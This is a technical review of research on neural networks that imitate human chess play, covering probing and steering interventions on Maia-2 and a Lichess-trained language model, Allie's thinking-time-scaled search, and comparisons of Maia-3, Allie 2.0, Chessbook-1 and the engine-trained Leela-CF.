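In one intervention, Jiao and colleagues froze all of Maia-2 except its output layer, which converts the final 1,024 numbers into a score for each move. That layer holds about 1.9 million weights, 8.2% of the network's total. Because the rest was frozen, the internal states that the probes had read did not change.

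The researchers retrained a separate output layer for each concept, using positions where the concept was present, the best move dealt with it, and the move Maia-2 predicted at the lowest rating was a blunder that did not. They did this for the 71 concepts with at least 500 such positions. They trained each layer on its positions at all 11 ratings, always with the best move as the correct answer.

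The table gives the percentage of held-out positions in which each version predicted the best move. It also includes the other intervention, described below, which amplifies internal features.

| Rating setting | Original | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
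| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

Retraining closed most of the gap between low and high ratings. At the settings where the original network had been wrong, the share of blunders fell from 52.5% to 8.0%, and the share of moves that ignored the concept fell from 93.7% to 4.1%.

How the positions were selected affects these figures. The lowest row averages two rating categories. The original network's accuracy is zero by definition in the category below 1100, so its accuracy in the 1100s must be about 29%. The table also leaves out the category for 2000 and above, where the original is always right by definition. The retrained layers' accuracy rises slowly, to 91.2% in the last row, so they probably do a little worse than the original at the top setting.

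### Did retraining add something new?

A new output layer might supply a rule for choosing moves that the network never had. Pálsson and Björnsson raise a similar concern about powerful probes, which can learn to compute a concept themselves. Jiao and colleagues reply that a linear layer can only reweight the numbers it receives, so the information behind the better moves must already have been available at low ratings.

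The information is present, but the board also contains everything needed to find the best move, so this doesn't show how much of the computation Maia-2 had already done. Training the same kind of layer directly on the board would help to measure that. If that layer also scored near 80%, the task would be easy and we would learn little about Maia-2 from the result. If it scored far lower, the rest of the network must have done most of the computation.

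Jiao and colleagues tested whether the new layers depended on training with low-rating states. They retrained the layers using only states from the highest rating, then tested them at every rating. Accuracy in the lowest band was still 80.0%, and in every band it was within 2.9 percentage points of the version trained on all ratings. The layers can therefore learn to choose moves from Maia-2's strongest setting alone and still work at its weakest.

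Retraining probably works because it increases the best move's lead over the blunder. The original output layer is also the same at every rating and right about all these positions at the highest one, but it often gives the best move only a small lead, likely because it learned to reproduce the proportions in which people choose moves. Suppose the best move's score is 0.5 higher than the blunder's at the highest rating, and lowering the rating shifts the difference by 1.5 in the blunder's favor. The blunder then leads by 1. If retraining increases the initial lead to 5, the same shift leaves the best move ahead by 3.5. In the checkmate puzzle described earlier, the mating move also remained a serious candidate at 1100.

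### Better in general, or better at one concept?

To check whether the retrained layers had simply become better at chess in general, Jiao and colleagues applied each layer to the test positions for the other concepts. From the 1200–1399 band upward, the layers did worse on these positions on average than the original network. The researchers take this as evidence that each layer makes better use of knowledge about its own concept rather than playing better everywhere.

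One would expect the same result if the selection of positions gave the layers a hint. For example, one concept is that the player to move has an insufficiently defended piece on e4. In every training and test position for this concept, the piece on e4 is in danger and the best move addresses the danger. A layer could improve a lot on these positions by always favoring moves that rescue the piece on e4, without detecting whether it needs rescuing. This would make the layer worse on positions about other squares.

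The hint gives only part of the answer, since the layer must still choose the right rescue. But deciding which of several features of a position matters most is a large part of playing chess, and the researchers made that decision by choosing the layer. A harder test would be to train a single output layer on all 71 concepts together, or to use positions where the piece on e4 is in danger but the best move is to ignore it, for example because there is a checkmate elsewhere.

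### Amplifying concept features

The other intervention leaves Maia-2's weights unchanged. Jiao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs turned a vector of 1,024 numbers from Maia-2's second attention block into 16,384 features. For each concept, they ranked the features by how well their activity distinguished positions with the concept from those without it. They then multiplied 1 to 20 of the top features by a factor of 2 to 20. Finally, they converted the result back into 1,024 numbers and ran the rest of Maia-2 on them to get its prediction.

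In the lowest band, this raised accuracy from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying randomly chosen features in the same way raised it only to 16.3%, so general disturbance of the network explains little of the gain. The share of moves that ignored the concept fell from 93.7% to 48.6%, but only to 83.8% with random features.

This is better evidence than the probes that Maia-2 uses these features, because its own output layer produces more suitable moves when they are amplified. The features can therefore influence the choice of move, although at strengths the network may not normally produce. The researchers again chose which concept to emphasize, so the network received the same hint as in the retraining.

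Unlike retraining the output layer, amplification changes the internal states, so it might improve play by adding information about the concept. Jiao and colleagues checked this by applying the earlier probes to the altered states. Average accuracy rose by 0.86 percentage points (90% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.98), just within the 1-point limit they had set for a negligible change. The rise is still larger than the typical spread of 0.57 points across ratings. The concepts became slightly easier to detect as well as more influential, but such a small rise in probe accuracy seems unlikely to explain a 28-point gain in best-move accuracy.

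### How much the selected positions can show

The researchers selected positions in which Maia-2 chooses the best move at its highest rating. Even a perfect result would only make the network's choices at its lowest setting match those at its highest. The experiments therefore don't show that Maia-2 can play better than its best imitation of people. Positions in which it is wrong at every rating would test that. If retraining the output layer also recovered the best move in such positions, when they were kept out of training, the network would contain useful information that it doesn't use at any setting.

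The concepts also describe only the current board. A network could represent that a knight is under attack but fail to compute what would happen after each way of saving it. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't cover multi-move plans or long-term judgments, and suggest both for future work.

The interventions also don't show where in the network the rating changes Maia-2's play. Jiao and colleagues stress that a successful repair at the output layer does not mean weak play originates there, because the ratings enter Maia-2 earlier, in its attention blocks. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) found that a higher rating makes Maia-3's deeper attention layers matter more to its choice of move.

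For the simple concepts tested, the evidence suggests that a low rating changes how Maia-2 uses information rather than removing it. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that this is the only way the rating affects play. More broadly, they argue that a model's weak performance can understate the information it represents.

### A chess language model that infers skill

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) studied networks that, unlike Maia-2, must infer skill from the moves alone. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 25 million and 50 million weights, to predict the next character in the text of 16 million Lichess games. Like the rating-capped transformers, they received no board, rules or ratings.

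Knowing the players' strength would help with this task, because strong and weak players continue differently from the same position. Karvonen trained linear probes on the networks' internal states between turns 25 and 35 to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The best probe on the larger network was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the best probe on an untrained network of the same size. The skill estimate was clearest in the final layer. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates skill while it computes the board state and possible moves, then uses the estimate to help choose a move.

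To test whether the estimate affects play, he averaged the network's internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. The resulting vector points from weak play toward strong play. He then added or subtracted a small multiple of this vector in the network's internal states and had each version play 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, which he estimates at about 1300 Elo. In half the experiments, the games began after 20 random moves. The table gives the networks' scores, with draws counted as half a win.

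| Network and start | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million weights, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million weights, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million weights, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million weights, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

For the larger network, the improvement is equivalent to about 230 Elo points after random moves and about 23 points from the normal start. The second figure may be a little high, because Karvonen reports the best of several settings. Subtracting the vector in games from the normal start weakens play by about 490 points. The vector may also capture other differences between strong and weak players' games, such as their choice of openings, but it clearly has a large effect on how well the network plays.

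Karvonen attributes the large gain to random moves looking like those of very weak players, which leads the network to predict more weak moves. When he applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random starts, it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. The probe was trained only on real games and may be unreliable on these, but the recovery in playing strength also supports his explanation. The larger network could play much better from these positions than it normally did, and bringing this out required no retraining.

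In games from the normal starting position, the network left much less of its ability unused. Karvonen notes that the players in the training games had an average rating of 1690, which he puts above the network's own level. The network already had stronger players to imitate, so its ability to predict good moves probably limited its play more than its estimate of the players' skill did.

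## Allie and the problem of matching human strength

A network can play well below the rating it is given as input. Allie predicts human moves about 4 percentage points more accurately than the original Maias, but without search it scored only 11% against people rated above 2400 on Lichess, even with its rating input set to match theirs. Zhang and colleagues, who presented Allie at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, wanted it to score about 50% against everyone from beginners to experts and still play like a person. To achieve this, they added a small search that runs longest in positions where a person would think longest.

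### A game as a list of moves

Allie treats a chess game like a text, whereas Maia treats the board somewhat like an image. Allie's vocabulary consists of 1,968 possible moves, each written as a starting square and a destination square, plus tokens for facts such as the time control. It reads the moves so far and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. It never receives the board position, so it has to infer where the pieces are from the moves.

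Allie uses the architecture of GPT-2 medium, a 2019 language model with 355 million weights. Zhang and colleagues started training from GPT-2's weights, which were learned from ordinary text, and replaced only the vocabulary. They cite other work in which language training helped with unrelated tasks, but they did not train a comparison model to measure how much it helped Allie.

The network learned the rules well. Its first choice was legal in practically every position from human games and in 99.9% of positions from games of random moves. The figure fell to 96.6% for random-game positions with the king in check, which allow few legal moves and are unlike anything in the training data.

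Allie represents ratings with two learned vectors, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000. Every other rating is a mixture of the two. For a player rated r, the input is

e = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (3000 − r) / 2500

Allie represents a player's rating as a mixture of two vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play. A rating of 1500 gives 60% of the weak vector and 40% of the strong one, and a rating of 2500 gives 20% and 80%. Each game begins with one such mixture for each player. Unlike in Maia-2, neighboring ratings therefore have similar inputs from the start of training, and players rated above 2000 don't all share the same input.

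### Is Allie short of data?

Zhang and colleagues started with all the blitz games played on Lichess in 2022 and discarded enough of them to make the numbers in each 100-point rating band roughly equal. This left 91 million games for training and 18,000 for testing. They trained Allie for about 40 passes through the training games, which took two weeks on eight graphics processors.

On the 884,049 test positions, Allie matched 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the Maia model closest to each player's rating. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, matched 53.7%, although as far as the researchers know, OpenAI had not trained it specifically for chess. Its prompt presented every game as Garry Kasparov against Magnus Carlsen, so only the moves indicated the real players' level.

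To find out what limits this accuracy, the researchers trained four variants:

| Variant | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Half the games, same number of training steps | −1.0 |
| All the games, half the training steps | almost none |
| Smaller network, 124 million weights | −1.2 |
| Larger network, 774 million weights | +0.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the amount of human data limits Allie more than its size does. A network twice as large did little better, and one trained on half the games did a full point worse. The conclusion holds only around Allie's present size, since a smaller network did even worse. The paper calls that network half-size, but it has about a third of the weights. The conclusion is also an extrapolation, because nobody trained Allie on more games.

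The researchers add that a data set ten times larger would be hard to build because a year of Lichess blitz is already a substantial part of all public games. That seems to underestimate the number of public games, since Tang and colleagues scanned more than 5 billion Lichess games for Maia-2. The shortage is probably of games by strong players, and a data set with equal numbers of games in every rating band can't grow much without more of them. Extra games by amateurs would help least at the ratings where Allie plays worst.

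### Thinking times, resignations and results

For every position in a training game, Allie makes three predictions: the move, the number of seconds the player spent on it and the result of the game. The training penalty adds two squared errors to the usual −log p for the move:

−log p + (predicted time − actual time)² + (predicted result − actual result)²

Allie's predicted thinking times have a correlation of 0.70 with the actual times. Allie underestimates long thinks, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to hedging, since most blitz moves take less than five seconds. The squared penalty makes this unavoidable, because the average time is the prediction that minimizes it. If nine players out of ten spend 2 seconds on a position and the tenth spends 22, the best single prediction is 4 seconds, much too short for the tenth player.

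Allie's vocabulary includes resignation as a move. Allie resigns when it gives resignation a higher probability than any legal move and its predicted result is below −0.9, close to a certain loss. Under this rule, Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human did and in 0.1% of those where the human played on. With about 25 test positions per player in each game, the 0.1% rate means Allie would resign prematurely about once in 40 games.

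The search uses Allie's predicted result as its value. The prediction correlated with the real results about as well as Stockfish's evaluation did after a search of a million positions, and slightly better at some stages of the game. This doesn't mean Allie evaluates positions as well as Stockfish, because Allie also receives the players' ratings, which help to predict the winner whatever the position. For the search, the value must correctly rank the positions that different moves lead to, and the ratings don't help with this because they are the same in all of them.

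Training uses no engine evaluations, but the game results supply information that the moves lack. A network trained only to copy moves would learn that players at some level often make a certain capture, but not that they usually lose afterward.

### Searching longer where people think longer

AlphaZero's search examines the same large number of positions before every move. Zhang and colleagues instead set the number of playouts for each move to

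N = k × t, rounded down

where t is the predicted human thinking time in seconds and k is a constant. They chose k so that the average over all positions was 50 playouts. If the average predicted time were 4 seconds, k would be 12.5. An obvious recapture with a predicted time of 1 second would then get 12 playouts, and a difficult decision with a predicted time of 12 seconds would get 150. They fixed the number of playouts, and not the time, so that Allie's strength wouldn't depend on the speed of the computer.

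In an ordinary tree search, more playouts also weaken the influence of the human policy, as the formula from Grill and colleagues implies. Zhang and colleagues cancel this effect by raising the exploration constant in proportion to the square root of the number of playouts, so a search four times as long gets a constant twice as large. The human policy therefore constrains long searches as strongly as short ones, but long searches examine more continuations and so estimate each move's value more reliably.

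Even 50 playouts require a lot of computation for a network of this size. According to the group's code repository, ippolito-cmu's *Allie the Chess Bot*, the search runs extremely slowly because it doesn't store the network's intermediate results for moves it has already processed.

### Games against 2,412 people

Zhang and colleagues put five programs on Lichess for several weeks, where they played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people:

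- Maia, using whichever of the nine networks was closest to the opponent's rating.
- Sampled Allie, which had its rating input set to the opponent's rating and drew moves at temperature 1.
- Greedy Allie, which had its rating input fixed at 2500 and always played the most probable move.
- Allie with fixed search, which was sampled Allie plus 50 playouts for every move.
- Allie with adaptive search, which used 50 playouts on average.

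The study's main measure is the skill calibration error. The researchers sorted the games into 200-point bands by the human's rating. For each band they used FIDE's tables to turn the program's score into a performance rating. The error for a band is the absolute difference

|program's performance rating − opponents' average rating|

A program that scores 50% in every band has an error of zero throughout.

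| Program | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Sampled Allie | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Greedy Allie | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Maia and sampled Allie roughly matched players rated up to about 2100 but did worse against stronger ones. Against players above 2400, sampled Allie scored 11.1% and Maia 12.5%. Greedy Allie lost three-quarters of its games against them. Its large calibration errors are expected because it played everyone with its rating input set to 2500. The researchers included it to see how strong the policy could be without search.

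Adaptive search stopped Allie from being too weak for the strongest players. Against the weakest players, Allie was already slightly too strong when it sampled moves without search, and both kinds of search made it stronger. Adaptive search had its largest error against this group, so a practice opponent for beginners would be better without search.

The mean error of 49 points is close to the smallest that a study of this size could measure. If the games were spread evenly over the five programs and eight bands, each combination would have about 187 games. Chance alone would then shift a performance rating by about 25 points, and a perfectly calibrated program would show a mean error of about 20. The 210-point difference between fixed and adaptive search against the strongest players is much too large to be due to chance with that many games, and probably would be even if that band had only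 40 games per program.

The two searches may not have used the same number of playouts in those games. Adaptive search averaged 50 playouts over all positions, but if Allie predicts longer thinking times in games between strong players, it would have used more than that against them. The researchers' explanation is that search helps more when it is concentrated at critical moments than when the same amount is spread evenly. That is plausible, because skipping 38 playouts on an obvious recapture doesn't weaken Allie's play.

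### Is 2528 a grandmaster's strength?

Zhang and colleagues describe Allie with adaptive search as having the strength of a grandmaster. But its opponents' ratings are from Lichess blitz and aren't equivalent to FIDE ratings. According to the paper, a Lichess rating of 2500 is at the 99.6th percentile, so about one player in 250 there is rated higher.

Maia's result suggests a second reason for caution. The study used Maia 1900 against the strongest group, and the public bot running that network had a blitz rating of 1644 in mid-2024. A player with that rating should score less than 1% against opponents rated near 2500, but Maia scored 12.5%. The public bot's rating may be too low, for the reasons discussed earlier. Strong players may also take a casual game against a research bot less seriously than a rated game against a person. If they do, the study overstates the strength of all five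 programs against this group. The order of the programs would stay the same, and adaptive search would still be far ahead of sampled play.

### Why good predictions can lose games

Search made Allie stronger but barely improved its move-matching accuracy, which rose by only 0.2 percentage points, to 55.9%, with both kinds of search. Adaptive search improved predictions mainly for players rated 2300 and above, in line with Jacob and colleagues' finding that search kept close to the human policy helps most with strong players. Against the strongest group, adaptive search raised Allie's performance by 392 points, while fixed search, with virtually the same accuracy, raised it by only 182.

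Accuracy counts every mismatch between the network's move and the human's equally. A network that picks a different one of three reasonable moves doesn't hurt its position, but a mismatch may lose the game when only one move is reasonable. Search can also replace a blunder with a sound move that the human didn't play either, which might save the game without changing the accuracy.

In *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, Marcus (2026) gives the extreme example of a network that puts 95% of its probability on the right move and 5% on strange blunders, and so blunders twice on average in a 40-move game. Even a smaller error would cause frequent blunders. Suppose a network predicts strong players perfectly, except that it puts 2% of its probability on blunders they never make. Its first choices stay the same, so its accuracy does too, and the average penalty in training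 rises by only 0.02. But its chance of getting through 40 moves without such a blunder is 0.98 to the 40th power, or 45%, so it would blunder in more than half of its games of that length.

A network can learn to make blunders that no player made. For example, a capture might be safe in some positions but lose the queen three moves later in others that look much the same. Suppose 60% of strong players make the capture when it is safe and none do when it isn't. If the two cases are equally common and the network can't tell them apart, its best prediction is a 30% chance of the capture in both. When it samples its moves from these predictions, it will lose its queen in 30% of the dangerous positions. The network blunders because it fails to calculate what follows the capture, and it would avoid the blunder if it copied the players perfectly.

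Always playing the most probable move fixes this example but fails in a similar one. Suppose every strong player makes the capture when it is safe, and the safe case is three times as common as the unsafe one. A network that can't distinguish the two cases gives the capture 75%, so greedy play loses the queen whenever the capture is unsafe. Searching a few moves ahead can handle both examples, because the position's estimated value drops once the queen is lost.

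Allie's results suggest that both kinds of error occur. Against the strongest players, greedy play performed 124 points better than sampled play, about a third of the gap between sampled Allie and its opponents. Unlucky draws from the policy can explain that third. The rest must come mostly from positions where the network's first choice was bad.

The players' comments fit this account. One opponent of sampled Allie, rated 2038, described a lost piece that "seemed to come out of nowhere" and was a bad sacrifice rather than a missed tactic. Another player, rated 1940, saw moves without a clear plan and found the bot much weaker than expected. A network could learn the kind of position in which people sacrifice a piece, yet be unable to check whether the sacrifice works.

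Many players also complained of blunders late in the game, even though Allie predicts human moves more accurately as games go on, with a jump near the end. Both can be true because late positions often leave a player only one sensible move, which is easy to predict, while a mistake in one of the harder positions usually can't be recovered from. A player rated 1998 thought that Allie didn't know what to do in the endgame even with adaptive search.

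In a survey after the games, 28.9% of respondents strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, against 24.8% for Maia. The difference was larger for enjoyment, at 38.6% for Allie and 27.5% for Maia. Everyone knew the opponent was a program, so the survey can't show whether people would have mistaken it for a person. Zhang and colleagues suggest a Turing test, in which players wouldn't know whether they were facing a person or a program.

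### Allie 2.0 and Chessbook-1

Allie now has a successor, Allie 2.0, which ippolito-cmu advertises as performing significantly better, running faster and supporting every time control, whereas the original supported only blitz. According to Marcus, Allie 2.0 has 5.6 billion weights, about 16 times as many as the original, and takes the clock times as input along with the moves.

Marcus makes a competitor, Chessbook-1, which provides the training games on the chess site Chessbook. In October 2026 Marcus compared it with Allie 2.0 and Maia-3 on games played in September, after all three networks' training data ends. The blitz test has 28,000 positions and leaves out moves made in time trouble. The other columns are Marcus's own grades out of 100.

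| Network | Weights | Blitz accuracy | Predicting moves | Matching strength | Play in time scrambles | Predicting thinking time | Predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessbook-1 | 199 million | 57.3% | 96 | 81 | 84 | 98 | 97 |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.3% | 85 | 56 | 57 | no such output | 80 |
| Allie 2.0 | 5.6 billion | 57.5% | 99 | 48 | 99 | 73 | 99 |

On blitz the three networks are statistically tied, although the largest has 70 times as many weights as the smallest. This agrees with the finding for the original Allie that extra size helps little. The networks may also be near the limit of how well anyone can predict human moves. An earlier post on Marcus's blog, *Improving in chess is hard* (2025), guessed that this limit is about 60%, because even the same person would often choose differently on another day. The limit depends on the players, since all three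 networks match about 48% of moves by players rated 600 to 1000 and about 63% of moves by players above 2600.

Model size and extra inputs matter more outside ordinary blitz. On 30,000 random positions from games at every speed, a third of them bullet, Allie 2.0 was about a point ahead of the others in most rating bands. Maia-3 fell behind mainly in bullet games and in the last seconds on the clock, which its training data doesn't cover.

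Including earlier moves in the input also helps a network play consistently. The 2025 post describes a previous network that at first received only the current board. When a sacrifice was available for many turns, a person would usually decide once whether to play it and stick to that decision. The network would go several moves without playing it, then play it after an unrelated quiet move. If it had a 5% chance of playing the sacrifice on each turn, it would do so within ten turns 40% of the time. The same network repeated moves in winning positions and let the game end in a draw. Marking the squares that pieces had recently visited was meant to fix both problems.

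The strength grades rank the networks in roughly the opposite order from the blitz accuracies, with Allie 2.0 best at predicting moves and worst at matching strength. Marcus writes that its strength drifts at both low and high ratings, and that Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ones. The comparison uses the probabilities each network gives to the legal moves, so it seems to test Allie 2.0 without the search that made its predecessor so well calibrated. The grades also aren't Elo errors, so Chessbook-1's grade of 81 can't be compared with the original Allie's error of 49 Elo points.

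Marcus designed the grading and had an obvious interest in the outcome, though Allie 2.0 still came first in three of the five categories, including play in time scrambles. An independent test would be most useful for matching strength, the category on which Chessbook-1's case as a sparring partner mainly rests.

Chessbook-1 also has a clear lead in thinking time. Marcus objects that Allie 2.0 predicts the time without regard to the move it is about to play. The original Allie worked this way too, and one of its opponents noticed. Allie had played a combination that ended with the capture of a rook, but then took several seconds to make the capture. The opponent remarked that a person who had seen the combination coming would have taken the rook at once.

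## Maia-3 and the same architecture trained on engine moves

The networks described so far differ in design, size and data as well as in what they learned to predict, so comparing them can't show how much strength a network loses by copying people. Monroe and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison by training one architecture, Chessformer, on human moves to make Maia-3 and on the choices of Leela's search to make Leela-CF.

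### How Chessformer works

Chessformer is a transformer with 64 tokens, one for each square of the board. For each position in the input, a token contains twelve numbers, one for each type of piece on each side. The number for the piece on the square is 1 and the rest are 0. Maia-3's input includes the current position and the seven before it, which makes 96 numbers per square.

Each token also contains two vectors of 128 numbers, one for the player's rating and one for the opponent's. As in Allie, each rating's vector is a weighted average of two learned vectors, one weak and one strong, but in Maia-3 these stand for ratings of 0 and 5000, so a rating of 2500 uses half of each. Nobody is rated 5000, so training never uses the strong vector on its own. Because the ratings are part of every token, they can affect all of Maia-3's layers, whereas Maia-2's encoder processes the board without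 them.

Attention compares tokens by their content, so a transformer needs some other way to represent where the tokens are in relation to each other. Language models often use the distance between words. Distance is a poor guide in chess, where two opposite corners are as far apart as possible but a bishop can cross from one to the other in a single move. Chessformer therefore adds a bias to each attention score:

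score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + Bᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ is the query from square i, kⱼ is the key from square j, d is their length, and B is a 64 × 64 grid of biases that the network computes from the position. In the two larger versions of Maia-3, the network compresses the whole board into 128 numbers and uses them to mix 128 learned 64 × 64 templates. Each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer) has its own mixture. A bias of 2 gives a square about 7.4 times the weight of another square with the same content score and no bias.

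In one of the paper's examples, White has a rook on c1. The content part of the score is high for important pieces anywhere on the board, and the bias is high for squares a rook's move away. The sum of the two is highest for a pinned black knight on c5.

To choose a move, the network computes one vector for each square as a starting point and another for each square as a destination. It multiplies the two sets of vectors to score each of the 4,096 pairs of squares. Another 256 scores cover pawn promotions, where the player also chooses the new piece. A separate output averages the 64 tokens and predicts a win, a draw or a loss.

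### Maia-3's accuracy

Maia-3 learned from Lichess blitz games played between January 2023 and July 2025. Monroe and colleagues sampled the games so that 22 rating groups were about equally represented. Twenty groups cover ratings from 600 to 2600 in 100-point bands, and the other two cover players below and above that range. They dropped all moves made after either player had less than 30 seconds left, as was done for the original Maia.

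The three versions all have eight layers and differ mainly in the width of their tokens. On Allie's test set, the version with 5 million weights matched 55.4% of human moves, the one with 23 million 56.6% and the one with 79 million 57.1%. The smallest is almost as accurate as Allie without search, though Allie has 70 times as many weights.

The seven earlier positions add 1.4 points to the smallest version's accuracy, and giving it 31 brought no further gain. Even without them, this version was 2 points more accurate than Maia-2, which also receives only the current position and has more than four times as many weights.

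These percentages apply only to the test set that produced them. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, reproduced the 57.1% on the original test data and then ran the same 79-million-weight network on games from May 2026. It matched 57.46% of moves when they filtered the positions as Monroe's group had, 57.04% when they included all blitz positions, and 55.45% when they added bullet and other speeds. The choice of positions changed the result by up to 2 points, more than the difference between the smallest and largest Maia-3 networks.

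### Have the predictions reached a limit?

Making the network 16 times larger, from 5 to 79 million weights, added only 1.7 points, of which 1.2 came from the step to 23 million. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling at low and intermediate ratings. They distinguish prediction errors that a better model could avoid from those that are unavoidable because people's choices vary. They argue that weaker players have simple reasons for their moves but are inconsistent, so a small network soon learns what it can and its accuracy levels off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to model.

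The results fit this account. Increasing model size helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones, and Maia-3's largest gains over Allie without search, up to 5 points, were for very strong play.

However, a network can also stop improving because its input lacks information, which adding more weights can't supply. Including earlier positions in the input improved predictions most for low-rated players, whose moves are supposed to be the most random, so some of that apparent randomness was predictable from information the network hadn't received.

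Clock information also helps predict human moves. Dziwniel and Lu trained a 23-million-weight Chessformer that also received the time control, both players' remaining time and the time spent on recent moves, and trained a second network in the same way without this information. The clock information raised accuracy from 55.46% to 56.19% overall, and by 2.45 percentage points when the player had less than 5% of the starting time left. Even with more than half the time left, the gain was 0.58 points, slightly more than Maia-3 gained on its own test by growing from 23 to 79 million weights. Maia-3's results may well be near the limit for predictions from ratings and recent positions, but human moves are somewhat more predictable when the clock is also known.

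Maia-3's lack of calculation also seems to limit how well it predicts the very strongest players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tested the 23-million-weight Maia-3 on a different test set, made up of rapid and blitz games by players rated 2500 and above. Maia-3 matched 60 to 63% of their moves. Carlson then trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities for its 16 most likely moves, using Stockfish's evaluation of each. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. Versions trained without Stockfish's evaluations improved very little on Maia-3, so the benefit came from the engine's calculation rather than the extra training data.

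The gains were slight below 2800, but Carlson had supplied few evaluations for blitz games at that level, so calculation might still help there. Players who secretly used an engine would also produce a gain like the one at the highest ratings. Carlson removed accounts that Lichess had flagged, and found a smaller benefit of the same kind in professional Go games from 2014 and 2015, before professionals had strong programs to copy.

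Some of the very strong play that Maia-3 learned to predict may have come from engines. Monroe and colleagues don't describe removing bots or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. Bots and flagged accounts supplied 12 to 42% of Carlson's samples at ratings from 2800 to 2900, and at least 76% above 3000, before they were removed. Carlson also considers Maia-3's rating input unreliable above 2600, where the training data puts all players in one group.

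### Leela-CF

Leela-CF has 191 million weights in 15 layers. Leela normally generates new games as it learns, but Monroe and colleagues used a fixed set of self-play games from a training run in April 2024. A transformer with 100 million weights had played these games, searching 600 positions per move, and the researchers kept only games played after its strength had leveled off. Leela-CF therefore also learned by imitation, but of a searching engine instead of people. It was trained to predict how the search divided its playouts among the possible moves, and who won.

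According to the paper, Leela-CF became stronger than the network that generated its data. But that network used search to choose the moves in the data, so Leela-CF may not be stronger than the play it was trained on.

The researchers tested two ways of choosing a move. The first plays the most probable move in the policy, which takes one pass through the network. The second evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best value. The researchers count both as searchless, but the second looks one move ahead and needs 20 or more passes. Maia-3 also plays from its policy, so the first method is the one to compare with it.

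They compared Leela-CF with networks from another project that had learned from an engine. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. Their networks use a more ordinary transformer to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning from a given position and move. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move and chooses the one with the highest prediction.

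The ratings in the table come from a tournament in which each pair of programs played 200 games. Their margins of error are about 36 to 42 points. The puzzle scores are for 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where a program must find the entire solution.

| Network | Weights | Method | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF | 191 million | Policy | 2374 | 93.5% |
| Leela-CF | 191 million | Value of each move | 2466 | 97.2% |
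| Ruoss and colleagues, largest | 270 million | Value of each move | 2299 | 94.2% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, smallest | 9 million | Value of each move | 2044 | 86.2% |
| Older convolutional Leela | 195 million | Policy | 2096 | 82.1% |
| Older convolutional Leela | 195 million | Value of each move | 2168 | 92.5% |

Leela-CF's policy is 278 points stronger than that of a convolutional network of nearly the same size. The advantage shrank to 105 to 112 points in 2,000-game matches where both networks guided a full search. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks also won three computer tournaments that included Stockfish.

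### What the ratings mean

Elo ratings are only relative, so a tournament between programs needs a rating fixed from outside the tournament. Monroe and colleagues set the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues at 2299, its Lichess blitz rating from games played nearly all against bots. The same network was rated 2895 when it played only people.

Leela-CF's 2374 therefore means that it was 75 points stronger than that network in games between programs, not that it plays like a person rated 2374. With the human result as the anchor, the same games would have given it a rating of 2970. That figure would be no more reliable, because a lead over other programs may not carry over to games against people.

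Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap of almost 600 points:

- People resign lost games, while bots play on. The network sometimes wanders in winning positions, since many moves look equally good to it, and this gives a bot the chance to escape.
- Bots and people on Lichess rarely play each other, so the two groups' ratings may have drifted apart.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably.

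They did not test which of these matters most. The human rating also rests on only 174 games.

### How much does the target matter?

Allie's opponents were the most comparable to this network's, since both played blitz against people on Lichess. Both are large transformers, with 355 million weights in Allie and 270 million in this network, and both learned from positions in human games on Lichess. With its rating input set to 2500 and no search, Allie performed at 2260 against the strongest group when it always played its most probable move. The network trained on Stockfish's evaluations was rated 2895, 635 points higher, although its positions came from far fewer games. Neither size nor training on engine games can explain that difference, so the training target must account for much of it.

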